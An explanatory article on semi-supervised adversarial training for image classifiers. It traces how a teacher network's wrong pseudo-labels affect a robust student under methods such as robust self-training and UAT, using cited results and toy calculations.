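# Pseudo-label noise in semi-supervised adversarial training: how a teacher's errors reach the robust model

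## What is semi-supervised adversarial training, and why does it rely on guessed labels?

Semi-supervised adversarial training teaches an image classifier to resist small input changes designed to fool it when most of the training images have no labels. First, an ordinary classifier, the teacher, learns from the labelled images and assigns a class to every unlabelled one. Then a second classifier, the student, trains on all the images, using the true labels where they exist and the teacher's guesses elsewhere, while an algorithm perturbs each image to try to make the student misclassify it. The guesses are called pseudo-labels, and the wrong ones are pseudo-label noise. The noise rate is the teacher's error rate on the unlabelled images.

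Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, 2019) and Alayrac, Uesato and colleagues (*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, 2019) independently proposed the method. Both groups concluded that the student does not need perfect labels. Later researchers saw pseudo-label quality as the method's bottleneck, which fits poorly with that conclusion.

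### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines the term formally, starting from an image x that the classifier correctly puts in class c. A second image z is an adversarial example for x if it is a valid image, lies within a distance ε of x, and is put in any class other than c. Without the limit ε, an attacker could succeed by replacing a photograph of a cat with a photograph of a truck.

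Most research on this subject measures distance by the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm). The usual limit is 8/255, which means that no colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by more than 8. People generally cannot see the difference.

Standard accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right when an attack may perturb each image within the limit. Stability is robust accuracy divided by standard accuracy, or the share of correct answers that remain correct under attack. A model that classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and 600 of those 900 correctly under attack, has 90% standard accuracy, 60% robust accuracy and 67% stability.

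Five image collections supply nearly all the measurements:

- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small colour training images (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes such as "dog", "deer" and "frog".
- CIFAR-100 has images of the same size and number, spread over 100 classes.
- SVHN has photographs of house-number digits, with about 73,000 core training images and 531,000 easier extra ones.
- STL-10 has ten classes, few labelled images and 100,000 images that come without labels.
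- TinyImageNet has 200 classes of everyday objects and animals.

### Measuring robustness by attack

Nobody can try every permitted perturbation of an image, so researchers run an attack and count the survivors. The workhorse is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts at the image, or at a random point within the limit, and computes how the classifier's loss would change with each pixel value. It then moves every pixel value a small step α in the direction that raises the loss. If the result has strayed beyond the limit, PGD pulls it back to the nearest permitted image, and the cycle repeats, typically for ten to a few dozen steps:

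$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

Here L is the loss, θ the network's parameters, y the true label and Π the pulling back.

Robust accuracy measured this way is only an upper bound, because PGD can miss adversarial examples that exist. Croce and Hein traced many such failures to PGD's fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers. The gradient of this loss shrinks to almost nothing when the network is nearly certain of the right class, and computer arithmetic can then round it to exactly zero. Multiplying all of a network's raw scores by a large constant is enough to cause this without changing any of its decisions. PGD then has no gradient to follow, so the model looks robust even though it isn't.

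Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks and counts an image as robustly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that doesn't change when the model's outputs are rescaled. The third, FAB, also uses gradients but searches differently. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs, without gradients. Croce and Hein tested the ensemble on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but two, and for 13 the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

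A robust accuracy figure means little unless the attack is named. The strongest model that Alayrac, Uesato and colleagues trained had a robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 63.65% under a 20-step gradient attack, 61.10% under PGD with 200 steps and 20 random restarts, and 56.30% under MultiTargeted, which targets each wrong class in turn. This seven-point spread for a single model is as large as many of the improvements that papers in this field report.

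### Adversarial training and TRADES

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

For each image x with label y, the inner maximization finds the permitted perturbation δ that gives the current network the highest loss. The outer minimization adjusts the parameters to reduce the average of these worst-case losses. In practice, a few steps of PGD approximate the inner maximum, and the network trains on the perturbed images as if they were ordinary ones.

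PGD isn't guaranteed to find the true maximum, but Mądry and colleagues had some reason to trust it. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 46% accuracy against PGD. Because every training step now contains an attack, adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training.

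TRADES, the method of Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, starts from a piece of bookkeeping. A classifier can fail under attack in two ways. Either it gets the clean image wrong to begin with (natural error), or it gets the clean image right but the image lies so close to the decision boundary that a permitted perturbation carries it across (boundary error). Robust error is exactly the sum of the two. TRADES gives each part its own term in the loss:

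$$L(f_\theta(x), y) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D\left(f_\theta(x),\, f_\theta(x')\right)$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss on the clean image x. The second term penalizes predictions that change under attack, with D measuring how much the class probabilities for the perturbed image x′ differ from those for x. The weight β controls the trade-off between standard accuracy and robustness. When Zhang and colleagues raised β from 1 to 6 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 49.14% to 56.61%, and standard accuracy fell from 88.64% to 84.92%.

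The label y appears only in the first term. The second term, the penalty, compares the network's output on an image with its output on a nearby image, so it can be computed on any image, labelled or not. Zhang and colleagues noted this and suggested that unlabelled images could improve the estimate of the second term.

### Why robustness needs more data

Adversarially trained networks are much more robust on their training images than on new ones. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) reports that on the CIFAR-10 test set, standard training gives 95.2% standard accuracy and 3.5% robust accuracy (accuracy under attack), while adversarial training gives 87.3% and 45.8%. On the training images, the adversarially trained network scores 100% even under attack. The network is evidently large enough to be robust, but much of its robustness doesn't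 carry over to new images. The usual remedy is more training data. Schmidt and colleagues had also proved, for an idealised problem with two bell-shaped classes, that a robust classifier needs far more examples than an accurate one.

More labelled data costs money because people have to do the labelling, whereas unlabelled images cost almost nothing to collect from the web. Alayrac, Uesato and colleagues split the robust error of the Mądry network in the same way as TRADES does. The network has about 87% standard accuracy and 46% robust accuracy, so of its 54 points of robust error, 13 come from misclassifying clean images and 41 come from answers that change under attack. In 2019, then, the existing labels seemed sufficient for dealing with the errors on clean images, and unlabelled images seemed suited to the larger problem of answers changing under attack.

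### Robust self-training, step by step

Carmon and colleagues' robust self-training (RST) takes a labelled set, an unlabelled set and any existing robust training method.

1. Train the teacher on the labelled images with the ordinary classification loss and no perturbations.
2. Run the teacher once over the unlabelled images and record its top class for each. These are hard pseudo-labels, one class per image. (A soft pseudo-label would record a probability for every class.) They never change afterwards.
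3. Train the student on both sets with a robust loss, giving the unlabelled part a weight w:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_{i} L_{\mathrm{robust}}(\theta, x_i, y_i) \;+\; w \sum_{j} L_{\mathrm{robust}}(\theta, \tilde{x}_j, \tilde{y}_j)$$

The tildes mark unlabelled images and their pseudo-labels. Carmon and colleagues used TRADES with β = 6 as the robust loss. The weight w can reduce the influence of the pseudo-labelled images, since true labels are usually more accurate than guesses and the labelled images may fit the task better. On CIFAR-10 they had ten times as many unlabelled images as labelled ones and built every training batch from 128 of each. This amounts to w = 0.1, so each pseudo-labelled image counted a tenth as much as a labelled one and the two sets had equal total weight.

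The teacher doesn't need to be robust to train a robust student, because it only labels clean images, and standard training makes it more accurate on those than adversarial training would. The teacher in the CIFAR-10 experiment reached 96.0% accuracy on the test set. An adversarially trained network with 87.3% standard accuracy would mislabel about three times as many images. The perturbations come in at the third step, where the robust loss generates them afresh as the student trains.

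Carmon and colleagues also ran the recipe on the same images with standard training in both stages. The student had 96.4% standard accuracy but 0% robust accuracy under their PGD attack. The extra images improve robustness only if the second stage trains for it.

### The CIFAR-10 result of 2019

For their main experiment, Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 images to the 50,000 labelled ones in CIFAR-10. The new images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. After removing near-copies of test images, they used a classifier trained to distinguish the ten CIFAR-10 classes from everything else to select the 50,000 most confident matches for each class. No person had checked the selected images, but calling them "unlabelled" is slightly inaccurate because the classifier had already sorted them and balanced them by class.

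The table gives accuracies on the CIFAR-10 test set at a perturbation limit of 8/255, under the reported attack that lowered each model's accuracy most. The stability column is the first figure divided by the second.

| Training method | Robust accuracy, best attack tried | Standard accuracy | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (2017) | 45.8% | 87.3% | 52% |
| TRADES | 55.4% | 84.9% | 65% |
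| Robust self-training, 500,000 extra images | 62.5% | 89.7% | 70% |
| Standard self-training, same images | 0% | 96.4% | 0% |

Robust self-training beat TRADES by seven points under attack and by almost five points on clean images. This was unusual, since methods of the time tended to improve one accuracy while lowering the other. Carmon and colleagues measured the 62.5% using a PGD attack with 40 steps and five random restarts, which they had tuned against their own model. Under the weaker PGD settings of earlier papers, the model's accuracy was 63.1%.

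The comparison with the published TRADES model is not exact, because that model used a somewhat larger network. When Carmon and colleagues trained their own network with TRADES on the labelled images alone, its robust accuracy peaked and then fell as training went on. The best saved version from that run had 54.1% robust accuracy under the same tuned attack. Robust accuracy did not fall this way when they added the extra images, so the extra data seems to have caused the gain. However, the robust accuracy reported with the extra data was measured before AutoAttack existed, and a stronger attack would probably have lowered it.

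### Three variants of unsupervised adversarial training

Alayrac, Uesato and colleagues called their family of methods unsupervised adversarial training (UAT). The name is a little misleading, since every variant also trains on some labelled images. The variants differ in how they train the student on an unlabelled image x.

UAT-OT (for "online targets") uses no teacher. It takes the student's current prediction on the clean image as the target and penalises the student when its prediction on the perturbed image x′ departs from it:

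$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D\left(p_{\hat\theta}(\cdot\,|\,x),\; p_{\theta}(\cdot\,|\,x')\right)$$

This is the TRADES penalty, except that the target is computed with a frozen copy of the parameters, marked by the hat on θ. Each training step can therefore move only the prediction on the perturbed image towards the target. The target still changes between steps as the student improves.

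UAT-FT (for "fixed targets") trains a standard teacher on the labelled images and has it label the rest once, just as robust self-training does. The student then goes through adversarial training in the Mądry form, with the pseudo-label ŷ in the place of the true label:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{CE}\left(\hat{y}(x),\; p_{\theta}(\cdot\,|\,x')\right)$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss. UAT-FT is nearly the same method as the adversarial version of robust self-training. They differ in the robust loss. UAT-FT compares the model's prediction on the perturbed image directly with the pseudo-label, while robust self-training uses the TRADES loss.

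UAT++ adds the two losses, weighting the online loss by 5, and applies both losses to labelled and unlabelled images. To save time, it reuses the perturbation found for the fixed-target loss when computing the online loss.

Alayrac, Uesato and colleagues compared the three variants on CIFAR-10 with a label budget (the number of training images that keep their true labels) of 4,000 and 32,000 further images as unlabelled data. Even UAT-OT, the weakest variant, was 12.9 points more accurate under a 20-step gradient attack than methods that used only the labelled images. UAT-FT did clearly better than UAT-OT when the unlabelled pool was large and about equally well when it was small. On SVHN the two performed similarly. UAT++ did better than both.

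### Why guess at all?

UAT-OT shows that a student can gain robustness from unlabelled images without any teacher, so using guessed labels needs a justification. The justification is partly convenience, since existing robust training methods work unmodified once every image has some label.

The more important reason is that stability alone is a poor goal. A classifier that gives every image the same answer is perfectly stable but useless. Zhang and colleagues give a toy example of such a classifier, which has zero boundary error but is wrong half the time. Alayrac, Uesato and colleagues saw a similar problem in practice. When they let the target change freely and supplied no fixed labels for the unlabelled images, the network learned to assign equal probability to every class on those images. Its test accuracy stayed close to chance, even without an attack. Freezing the target fixed this,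 and so did pseudo-labels, which tie each image to one class.

Experiments from 2019 also favour guessed labels, though not by a huge margin. Carmon and colleagues adapted virtual adversarial training, a semi-supervised method that rewards consistent predictions and uses no pseudo-labels, to the robust setting. Robust self-training beat it by 3 to 6 points. UAT-FT's advantage over UAT-OT on CIFAR-10 also supports using guessed labels.

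Even a good teacher guesses many labels wrong at this scale. If the CIFAR-10 teacher was wrong as often on the 500,000 web images as on the test set, about 20,000 of its pseudo-labels were false. The true number is unknown because nobody labelled those images by hand.

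## By what route does a wrong pseudo-label reach the robust model?

Suppose one of those false labels is "dog" for a photograph of a cat. The student trains on this pair many times. The pair's effect on the student depends on where the label appears in the loss, which differs among the 2019 methods.

### Where the label enters each loss

Robust self-training uses the TRADES loss, so the pseudo-label enters only the cross-entropy on the unperturbed photograph. The stability penalty instead uses an attack that searches for the perturbation that changes the student's prediction most, whatever that prediction is.

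The penalty can still spread an error, because it trains the student to make its predictions on perturbed versions of the photograph match its prediction on the original. If the cross-entropy term has taught the student to answer "dog" here, the penalty extends that error to all the permitted perturbations. If the student still answers "cat", because thousands of correctly labelled cats outweigh this mislabelled one, the penalty extends the correct answer instead.

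In UAT-FT, the label does two jobs. It is the target on the perturbed image, and it also steers the attack that produces the perturbed image. The training attack of Uesato and colleagues lowers a margin, which is the network's raw score Z for the labelled class minus the highest score among the other classes:

$$Z_{\hat{y}}(x') - \max_{i \neq \hat{y}} Z_i(x')$$

With a correct label, lowering the margin moves the image towards the decision boundary and, if possible, over it. Training on the perturbed image teaches the student to resist the perturbations that a real attacker would use. If the cat photograph is labelled "dog" and the student already recognises cats, the strongest rival of "dog" is often "cat". The margin is then negative from the start, and the attack makes it more negative by raising the "cat" score and lowering the "dog" score. This moves the photograph further into the cat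 region, where the loss trains the student to answer "dog". With ten classes, the strongest rival may instead be "deer", and the attack then moves the photograph towards that class. The student also gets no practice on this photograph against perturbations that would make it mistake the cat for a dog.

Even a correct label becomes slightly less accurate when training applies it to a perturbed image. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) shows that a perturbation distorts the true distribution of labels, but training usually keeps the clean image's label. The paper traces robust overfitting, the late fall in robust accuracy on new images, to this mismatch. A UAT-FT target can therefore be wrong because the teacher erred, because the perturbation changed the right answer, or both.

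UAT-OT takes its target from the student instead of a pseudo-label, so the student's mistakes replace the teacher's. PGD attacks whichever class the student currently ranks first. If the student classifies the cat photograph as a dog, it is trained to keep that prediction under perturbation, although the prediction, unlike a fixed pseudo-label, can change later in training.

UAT++ saves time by reusing the fixed-target perturbation in the online term, so the pseudo-label steers the attack there too. On the mislabelled cat, the online term then compares the clean photograph with a version to which the student assigns an even higher probability of being a cat. The student's predictions are fairly stable in that direction, so the term should help less on mislabelled images than its label-free formula suggests. This follows from the algorithm, but nobody seems to have measured it.

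| Method | Where the pseudo-label is a target | Does it steer the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Robust self-training | On the clean image | No |
| UAT-FT | On the perturbed image | Yes |
| UAT-OT | Nowhere | No |
| UAT++ | On the perturbed image | Yes, in both terms |

### A worked example with one weight

A toy classifier shows how much difference the attack makes. The numbers are a calculation for illustration and come from no published experiment.

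Let the input be a single number x and the label y either +1 or −1. A logistic classifier with weight w gives the class +1 the probability σ(wx), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Its loss is log(1 + e^(−ywx)), and one training example pulls on the weight with a force of

$$|x|\;\sigma(-y\,w\,x)$$

The σ part measures how far the classifier's prediction is from the given label, and |x| measures how strongly the weight acts on this input. With w = 2 and an input of 0.5 whose true class is +1, the classifier gives the true class a probability of 73%. Training on the correct label raises the weight, while training on the wrong one lowers it. In adversarial training, the attacker may shift the input by 0.3 in whichever direction raises the loss.

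| Training | Label | Input after attack | Pull on the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Right | 0.5 | 0.134 up |
| Standard | Wrong | 0.5 | 0.366 down |
| Adversarial | Right | 0.2 | 0.080 up |
| Adversarial | Wrong | 0.8 | 0.666 down |

The wrong label pulls 2.7 times as hard as the right one in standard training and about 8.3 times as hard in adversarial training. The attack moves the correctly labelled input towards the boundary, where the weight has little effect on the output, and moves the mislabelled input out to 0.8, where the weight has four times as much effect. This factor of four accounts for the whole increase, because the other factor, how wrong the classifier is by the given label, differs less between the two labels than in standard training (2.1 times against 2.7).

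Suppose every input in a data set is at 0.5 and a fixed share of the labels are wrong. Standard training keeps the weight positive, and so the answers right, until half the labels are wrong. Adversarial training in the UAT-FT form reduces the weight to zero once a fifth are wrong, and the model then gives both classes a probability of one half. With the robust self-training loss, the threshold returns to one half, because the label term has the same effect as in standard training, and the penalty is the same for either label and approaches zero as the weight does.

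*Combining Adversaries with Anti-adversaries in Training* (Zhou, Yang and Wu, 2023) supports this mechanism with a theoretical analysis of a related model, in which linear classifiers are trained on two bell-shaped classes, one of which contains flipped labels. It concludes that attacking the mislabelled examples worsens both the trade-off between accuracy and robustness and the balance between the two classes. It recommends perturbing these examples in the direction that lowers the loss, which requires knowing which labels are wrong. In the toy example, this would move the mislabelled input to 0.2 and cut its pull from 0.666 to 0.120, which is even less than in standard training.

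The toy model leaves out a lot. It has only one weight, so a wrong label can do damage only by weakening the rule that every other input relies on. A deep network can store an odd example separately or ignore it. The toy model also places the mislabelled input well inside its true class, where a competent teacher would rarely make a mistake. Finally, all its inputs sit at one point, so it leaves out the effect of neighbouring images, which matters.

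### Correct neighbours push back

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels*, compared standard training with adversarial training in the Mądry form, the robust loss that UAT-FT uses. They flipped 20% or 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels at random and tracked how well each network fitted the flipped labels. By epoch 100, the standard network fitted them as well as the correct ones, while the adversarially trained network still fitted the flipped labels much less well than the correct ones.

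Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the way adversarial training applies each image's label to the points around it. Training on a correctly labelled cat teaches the network to predict "cat" for all permitted perturbations of that image. When a mislabelled cat lies among many correctly labelled ones, their perturbations come close to it, so the network can't easily learn to predict "dog" in a small region around it. To check this, Zhu and colleagues sampled 100 points near each mislabelled image and measured how uncertain the network's predictions were there. The adversarially trained network stayed uncertain throughout training. The standard network grew confident after about epoch 60, which means that it had learned to predict the wrong label in small regions around the mislabelled images.

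A wrong label can therefore affect each training step more than a correct one without determining what the model finally learns. The toy example measures the effect of each label, while Zhu and colleagues measured how well the trained model performed. On MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits, adversarial training on noisy labels did about as well as training without noise. On CIFAR-10, the wrong labels still did some harm.

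This defence works only if correct labels outnumber wrong ones among similar images. That is nearly always true when labels are flipped at random, but a teacher that mistakes one ginger cat for a dog may well do the same with the next. The defence may also be weaker in practice. Uesato and colleagues noticed that UAT-FT reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on its training data, while UAT-OT and UAT++ stayed below 80% on the same schedule. If the training data in that measurement included the pseudo-labelled images, the UAT-FT student had learned nearly all of the teacher's mistakes. They warn that they examined this observation much less carefully than their main results.

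### Does the position of the label decide the damage?

In the available comparison, UAT++ copes with a bad teacher better than robust self-training does, although the loss analysis alone would suggest the opposite. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Low-Label Regime*, Yang, Kong and Kim trained both methods with 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 1,000 on SVHN and STL-10. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was nearly the same, at 46.7% for robust self-training and 46.5% for UAT++. On CIFAR-100, where a teacher with 4,000 labels makes far more mistakes, robust self-training had 14.7% and UAT++ had 19.7%, although their standard accuracies were within half a point of each other. UAT++ was also ahead by more than four points on SVHN and by six on STL-10.

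UAT++ seems to gain back whatever it loses by putting wrong labels on perturbed images, perhaps because it trains on those images more directly. These comparisons are between whole methods, so they can't isolate the effect of the label's position, but they do rule out the idea that position alone determines the results.

Wu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Semi-supervised Adversarial Robustness via Noise-aware Online Robust Distillation*, blame the second stage more directly. They gave several robust training methods equally noisy CIFAR-100 pseudo-labels. The method using hard labels had the lowest AutoAttack accuracy, which they attribute to the wrong labels. They call this method basic robust self-training and identify the version as UAT++, which uses the pseudo-label both to generate the attack and as the training target for the perturbed image. Their own method applies the pseudo-label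 to the clean image instead. It also softens the labels and keeps updating them, so its success doesn't show which change helped.

Carmon and colleagues tested an adaptation of virtual adversarial training that applied only the stability penalty to the 500,000 web images. It used no pseudo-labels, so wrong ones could not affect the student. The student had 83.2% standard accuracy and 56.5% robust accuracy under their PGD attack, compared with 89.7% and 62.5% for the same network trained with pseudo-labels. Labels from a 96% accurate teacher therefore do far more good than harm. Carmon and colleagues offer two possible reasons: the pseudo-labels were accurate enough to give a good direct signal, and a robust network never becomes accurate enough on clean images to learn well from its own predictions.

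### Robust accuracy as a product

TRADES splits robust error into natural error, R_nat, and boundary error, R_bdy, and this split helps show how much harm a wrong label does.

Write A for standard accuracy, which is 1 − R_nat, and S for stability. Of the share A that the classifier gets right, a fraction 1 − S changes under attack, so the boundary error is A(1 − S). Robust accuracy is what remains:

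$$1 - R_{\mathrm{nat}} - R_{\mathrm{bdy}} = A - A(1 - S) = A \times S$$

A wrong pseudo-label can lower either factor of robust accuracy, standard accuracy (A) or stability (S). A falls if the student repeats the teacher's mistake on similar test images, and S falls if the label disturbs training near the decision boundary, as it can in UAT-FT. For small changes, losing one point of standard accuracy lowers robust accuracy by S points, and losing one point of stability lowers it by A points. At 80% standard accuracy and 60% stability, these losses are 0.6 and 0.8 points.

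When Carmon and colleagues trained their student without pseudo-labels, its robust accuracy fell by six points. Its standard accuracy fell by 6.5 points, while its stability fell only from 69.7% to 67.9%. The drop in standard accuracy accounts for about 4.5 of the six lost points, and the drop in stability for about 1.5. In robust self-training, then, the label term mainly improves accuracy on clean images, and the penalty, which needs no labels, provides most of the stability. Wrong pseudo-labels probably also do their damage mainly through standard accuracy, at least with this loss.

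### The teacher as a ceiling

Uesato and colleagues expect that, with enough unlabelled data, UAT-FT will recover a smoothed version of the teacher, which gives the teacher's answers on clean images and keeps those answers under small perturbations. Hard pseudo-labels record the teacher's decisions without marking which ones are wrong. As the unlabelled images come to outnumber the labelled ones, the student gets the lowest loss by reproducing those decisions everywhere, so it learns the teacher's errors along with its correct answers and makes both robust.

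If e is the teacher's error rate, the student's standard accuracy can then be at most 1 − e, and its robust accuracy at most

$$S\,(1 - e)$$

At 60% stability, robust accuracy can reach at most 54% if the teacher has 10% error, and at most 48% if it has 20% error. Each extra point of teacher error lowers this limit by about 0.6 points.

Uesato and colleagues found that, in ordinary training without attacks, the student's accuracy fell by 0.78 points for each extra point of teacher error. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would have lost a full point. They attribute the difference to the 4,000 true labels that the student also had. Yang and colleagues likewise observed that a student trained without attacks did not outperform its teacher.

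A robust student can still be more accurate than its teacher. On SVHN, Carmon and colleagues' teacher had 96.6% test accuracy, while the robust student that learned from its labels had 97.1%, and accuracy varied by only about 0.1 points between training runs. On CIFAR-10 with few labels, the robust student was also slightly more accurate than its teacher. Part of the correction may come from the true labels, and part from the crowding-out that Zhu and colleagues describe, in which the labels of neighbouring examples override a mistaken one. On CIFAR-10, the choice of web images may also have given the student some information from the missing labels, because the classifier that selected the images was trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels. Carmon and colleagues doubt that this changed much.

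The teachers also differed, which may explain why Yang and colleagues saw no such gain. Their teacher had already learned from the unlabelled images through FixMatch, a semi-supervised method that trains a network on its own confident predictions. A student has more room to improve on a teacher that has seen only the labelled images.

The teacher's accuracy limits the student only when the student comes close to matching it. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment of 2019, the teacher had 96.0% accuracy and the robust student 89.7%. Adversarial training had lowered the student's accuracy by about six points, more than the teacher's error rate. A slightly better or worse teacher would probably have changed little, so the 0.6-point figure should not be applied to this experiment. With only a few thousand labels, the student is about as accurate as the teacher, and the teacher's errors limit the student's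 accuracy. A researcher with all the CIFAR-10 labels in 2019 and one with a few hundred in 2024 could therefore reach different conclusions about how much pseudo-label quality matters, and both be right.

### Would the mislabelled images have failed anyway?

The figure of 0.6 assumes that the teacher is as likely to err on sturdy images as on fragile ones. But a teacher errs mostly on hard images, such as a cat in poor light, and the student might misclassify those same images under attack even if it had trained on perfect labels. If so, a wrong label on such an image lowers standard accuracy but not robust accuracy.

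Suppose a student classifies 800 of 1,000 test images correctly, and still classifies 480 of those correctly under attack. A worse teacher then makes it misclassify 50 more.

| Where the 50 new errors fall | Correct | Correct under attack | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| On fragile images only | 750 | 480 | 64% |
| On correct images at random | 750 | 450 | 60% |
| On sturdy images only | 750 | 430 | 57% |

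If the hopeful view is right, stability should rise as the teacher gets worse, because the teacher's errors remove fragile images from the correctly labeled pool.

Some evidence about hard images is encouraging. Zhu and colleagues counted the PGD steps needed to push each training image away from its given label, and the count separated typical images from rare ones and correct labels from wrong ones. Unusual images sit nearer the boundary, and a teacher with few labels presumably gets those wrong. Zhou and colleagues build on an earlier proof that when one of two bell-shaped classes is more spread out, an ordinary linear classifier makes more errors on it, and adversarial training with the same perturbation limit for both classes widens the gap in both standard and robust error. In that setting, the class on which a teacher makes the most errors is also the one on which a robust student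 does worst.

In the toy classifier, too, a wrong label does less damage on a hard example. Moving the input from 0.5 to 0.1 brings it close enough to the boundary for the attack to carry it across, so even a correct label now pulls the weight down, by 0.120. A wrong label pulls it down by 0.276. Replacing the correct label with the wrong one therefore changes the pull by 0.156, about a fifth of the 0.746 change for the input at 0.5.

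However, none of this traces a teacher's actual mistakes, and the accuracies of trained students fit the hopeful view poorly. The UAT++ student that Wu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with labels for 10% of the images had 76.3% standard accuracy and 46.1% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. With labels for 1%, the figures were 49.8% and 27.2%. About 30% of images were fragile for the better student, meaning it classified them correctly only when they were not attacked. If the 27-point loss in standard accuracy had fallen entirely on those images, robust accuracy would have stayed at 46%. Instead it fell by 19 points, and stability, the share of correctly classified images that remain correct under attack, fell from 60% to 55%.

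Some of that fall may have other causes, since having so few true labels also harms the student in other ways. The overlap could also be real for a good teacher's few mistakes but disappear once a poor teacher starts to mislabel easy images. A direct test would take little compute. It would train one student on true labels, attack it, and count how many of the images a teacher mislabels are ones this student gets wrong under attack anyway. Nobody appears to have published this test. Until someone does, a loss of 0.6 points for each point of teacher error is a reasonable working figure at 60% stability wherever the ceiling binds, and it remains unproven that errors do less damage when they fall on hard images.

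## How does pseudo-label noise differ from ordinary label noise?

Most experiments on wrong labels use random flips, in which the researcher gives a wrong class to randomly chosen training images. A teacher's mistakes depend on what the images look like, so findings about random flips may not apply to pseudo-labels. Human annotation errors fall between random flips and teacher mistakes.

| | Random flips | Human errors | Teacher errors |
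|---|---|---|---|
| Does the error depend on the image? | No | Yes, unusual images attract more errors | Yes, entirely |
| Do errors concentrate between similar classes? | Only if the researcher restricts the flips | Largely | Largely |
| Does more data average the errors out? | Yes | Partly | No |
| Can a network learn the errors as a pattern? | No, only one by one | Partly | Yes |
| Does each label come with a confidence score? | No | Rarely | Yes |
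| Is a clean subset known? | Usually not | Usually not | Yes, the labelled images |
| What sets the error rate? | The researcher | Annotators' care and the difficulty of the images | The label budget, the teacher's training and the difficulty of the task |

### Errors that come in blocks

Suppose a training set with ten classes contains 100 nearly identical photographs of cats in dark rooms. If a researcher changes 40% of the set's labels to other classes at random, about 60 of these photographs keep the label "cat", and each of the other nine classes gets four or five. A network that makes the same prediction for all 100 fits these labels best by predicting "cat", and adding more such photographs makes a "cat" majority more certain. A teacher that mistakes cats in dark rooms for dogs may label all 100 "dog", and adding more such photographs then increases support for the wrong label.

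Guarantees from research on noisy labels therefore don't cover pseudo-labels. *Nrat* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) restates one such guarantee for a special family of loss functions. Training on noisy labels leads to the same best classifier as training on clean ones if, among other conditions, images of each class keep their correct label more often than they receive any particular wrong one. A teacher with 90% accuracy may well meet that condition for cats as a whole. But the guarantee also assumes that every cat is equally likely to be mislabeled, and here the teacher mislabels only the dark-room cats.

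Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?*, use a small example to illustrate how such blocks of errors arise. A teacher trained on only a few labelled circles and triangles separates them perfectly with a vertical line, but the line cuts across the natural groups in the unlabelled data, so the teacher mislabels several circles and triangles at once. Because these errors all come from one misplaced boundary, a student with the same architecture can reproduce them exactly without memorising any single image.

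An advantage of pseudo-labels over ordinary noisy labels is that the teacher provides a confidence score for each one. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Triple Expert Learning from Noisy Labels for Semi-Supervised Vision Foundation Model Adaptation*, found a high error rate among low-confidence pseudo-labels and a much lower one among high-confidence ones, although they studied large pretrained models without adversarial training. Zhu and colleagues tested a different score, the number of PGD steps needed to change the model's prediction, using an adversarially trained network to label 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images. For most images, the prediction stayed the same through all ten steps, and most of those images had been labelled correctly. Accuracy was low on the minority whose predictions changed within six steps.

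The labelled images also form a known clean subset, whereas in an ordinary noisy data set any label may be wrong. But a teacher usually classifies its own training images almost perfectly, so a researcher who wants to estimate its error rate has to hold back some labelled images, leaving fewer for training.

Wu and colleagues report that existing methods often mislabel more than 45% of CIFAR-100 images when fewer than 10% have true labels. By comparison, when three people labelled each image and the majority decided, about 40% of the labels were wrong on CIFAR-100 and about 9% on CIFAR-10.

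### Why memorised flips create vulnerable points

A large network can fit every label in its training set, including the wrong ones, and still classify new images well, which researchers call benign overfitting. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) proved in *How benign is benign overfitting?* that such a network can still be very vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

Their theorem concerns data that fall into small balls of radius ρ, each containing images of a single class. In the simplest case, n equally likely balls contain all the data, and each training label flips with probability η. Suppose the number of training examples m satisfies

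$$m \;\ge\; \frac{n}{\eta}\,\log\frac{n}{\delta}$$

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every ball contains at least one mislabelled example. A new image in the same ball lies within 2ρ of that example. A classifier that has fitted all the training labels gives the wrong answer at that example, so an attacker can succeed by moving the new image there. With 100 balls and 10% of labels flipped, about 9,200 training examples are enough to make every image vulnerable with at least 99% probability.

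Extra data therefore helps a classifier that follows the local majority, but it can hurt one that fits every label, because each additional wrong label can create another vulnerable point.

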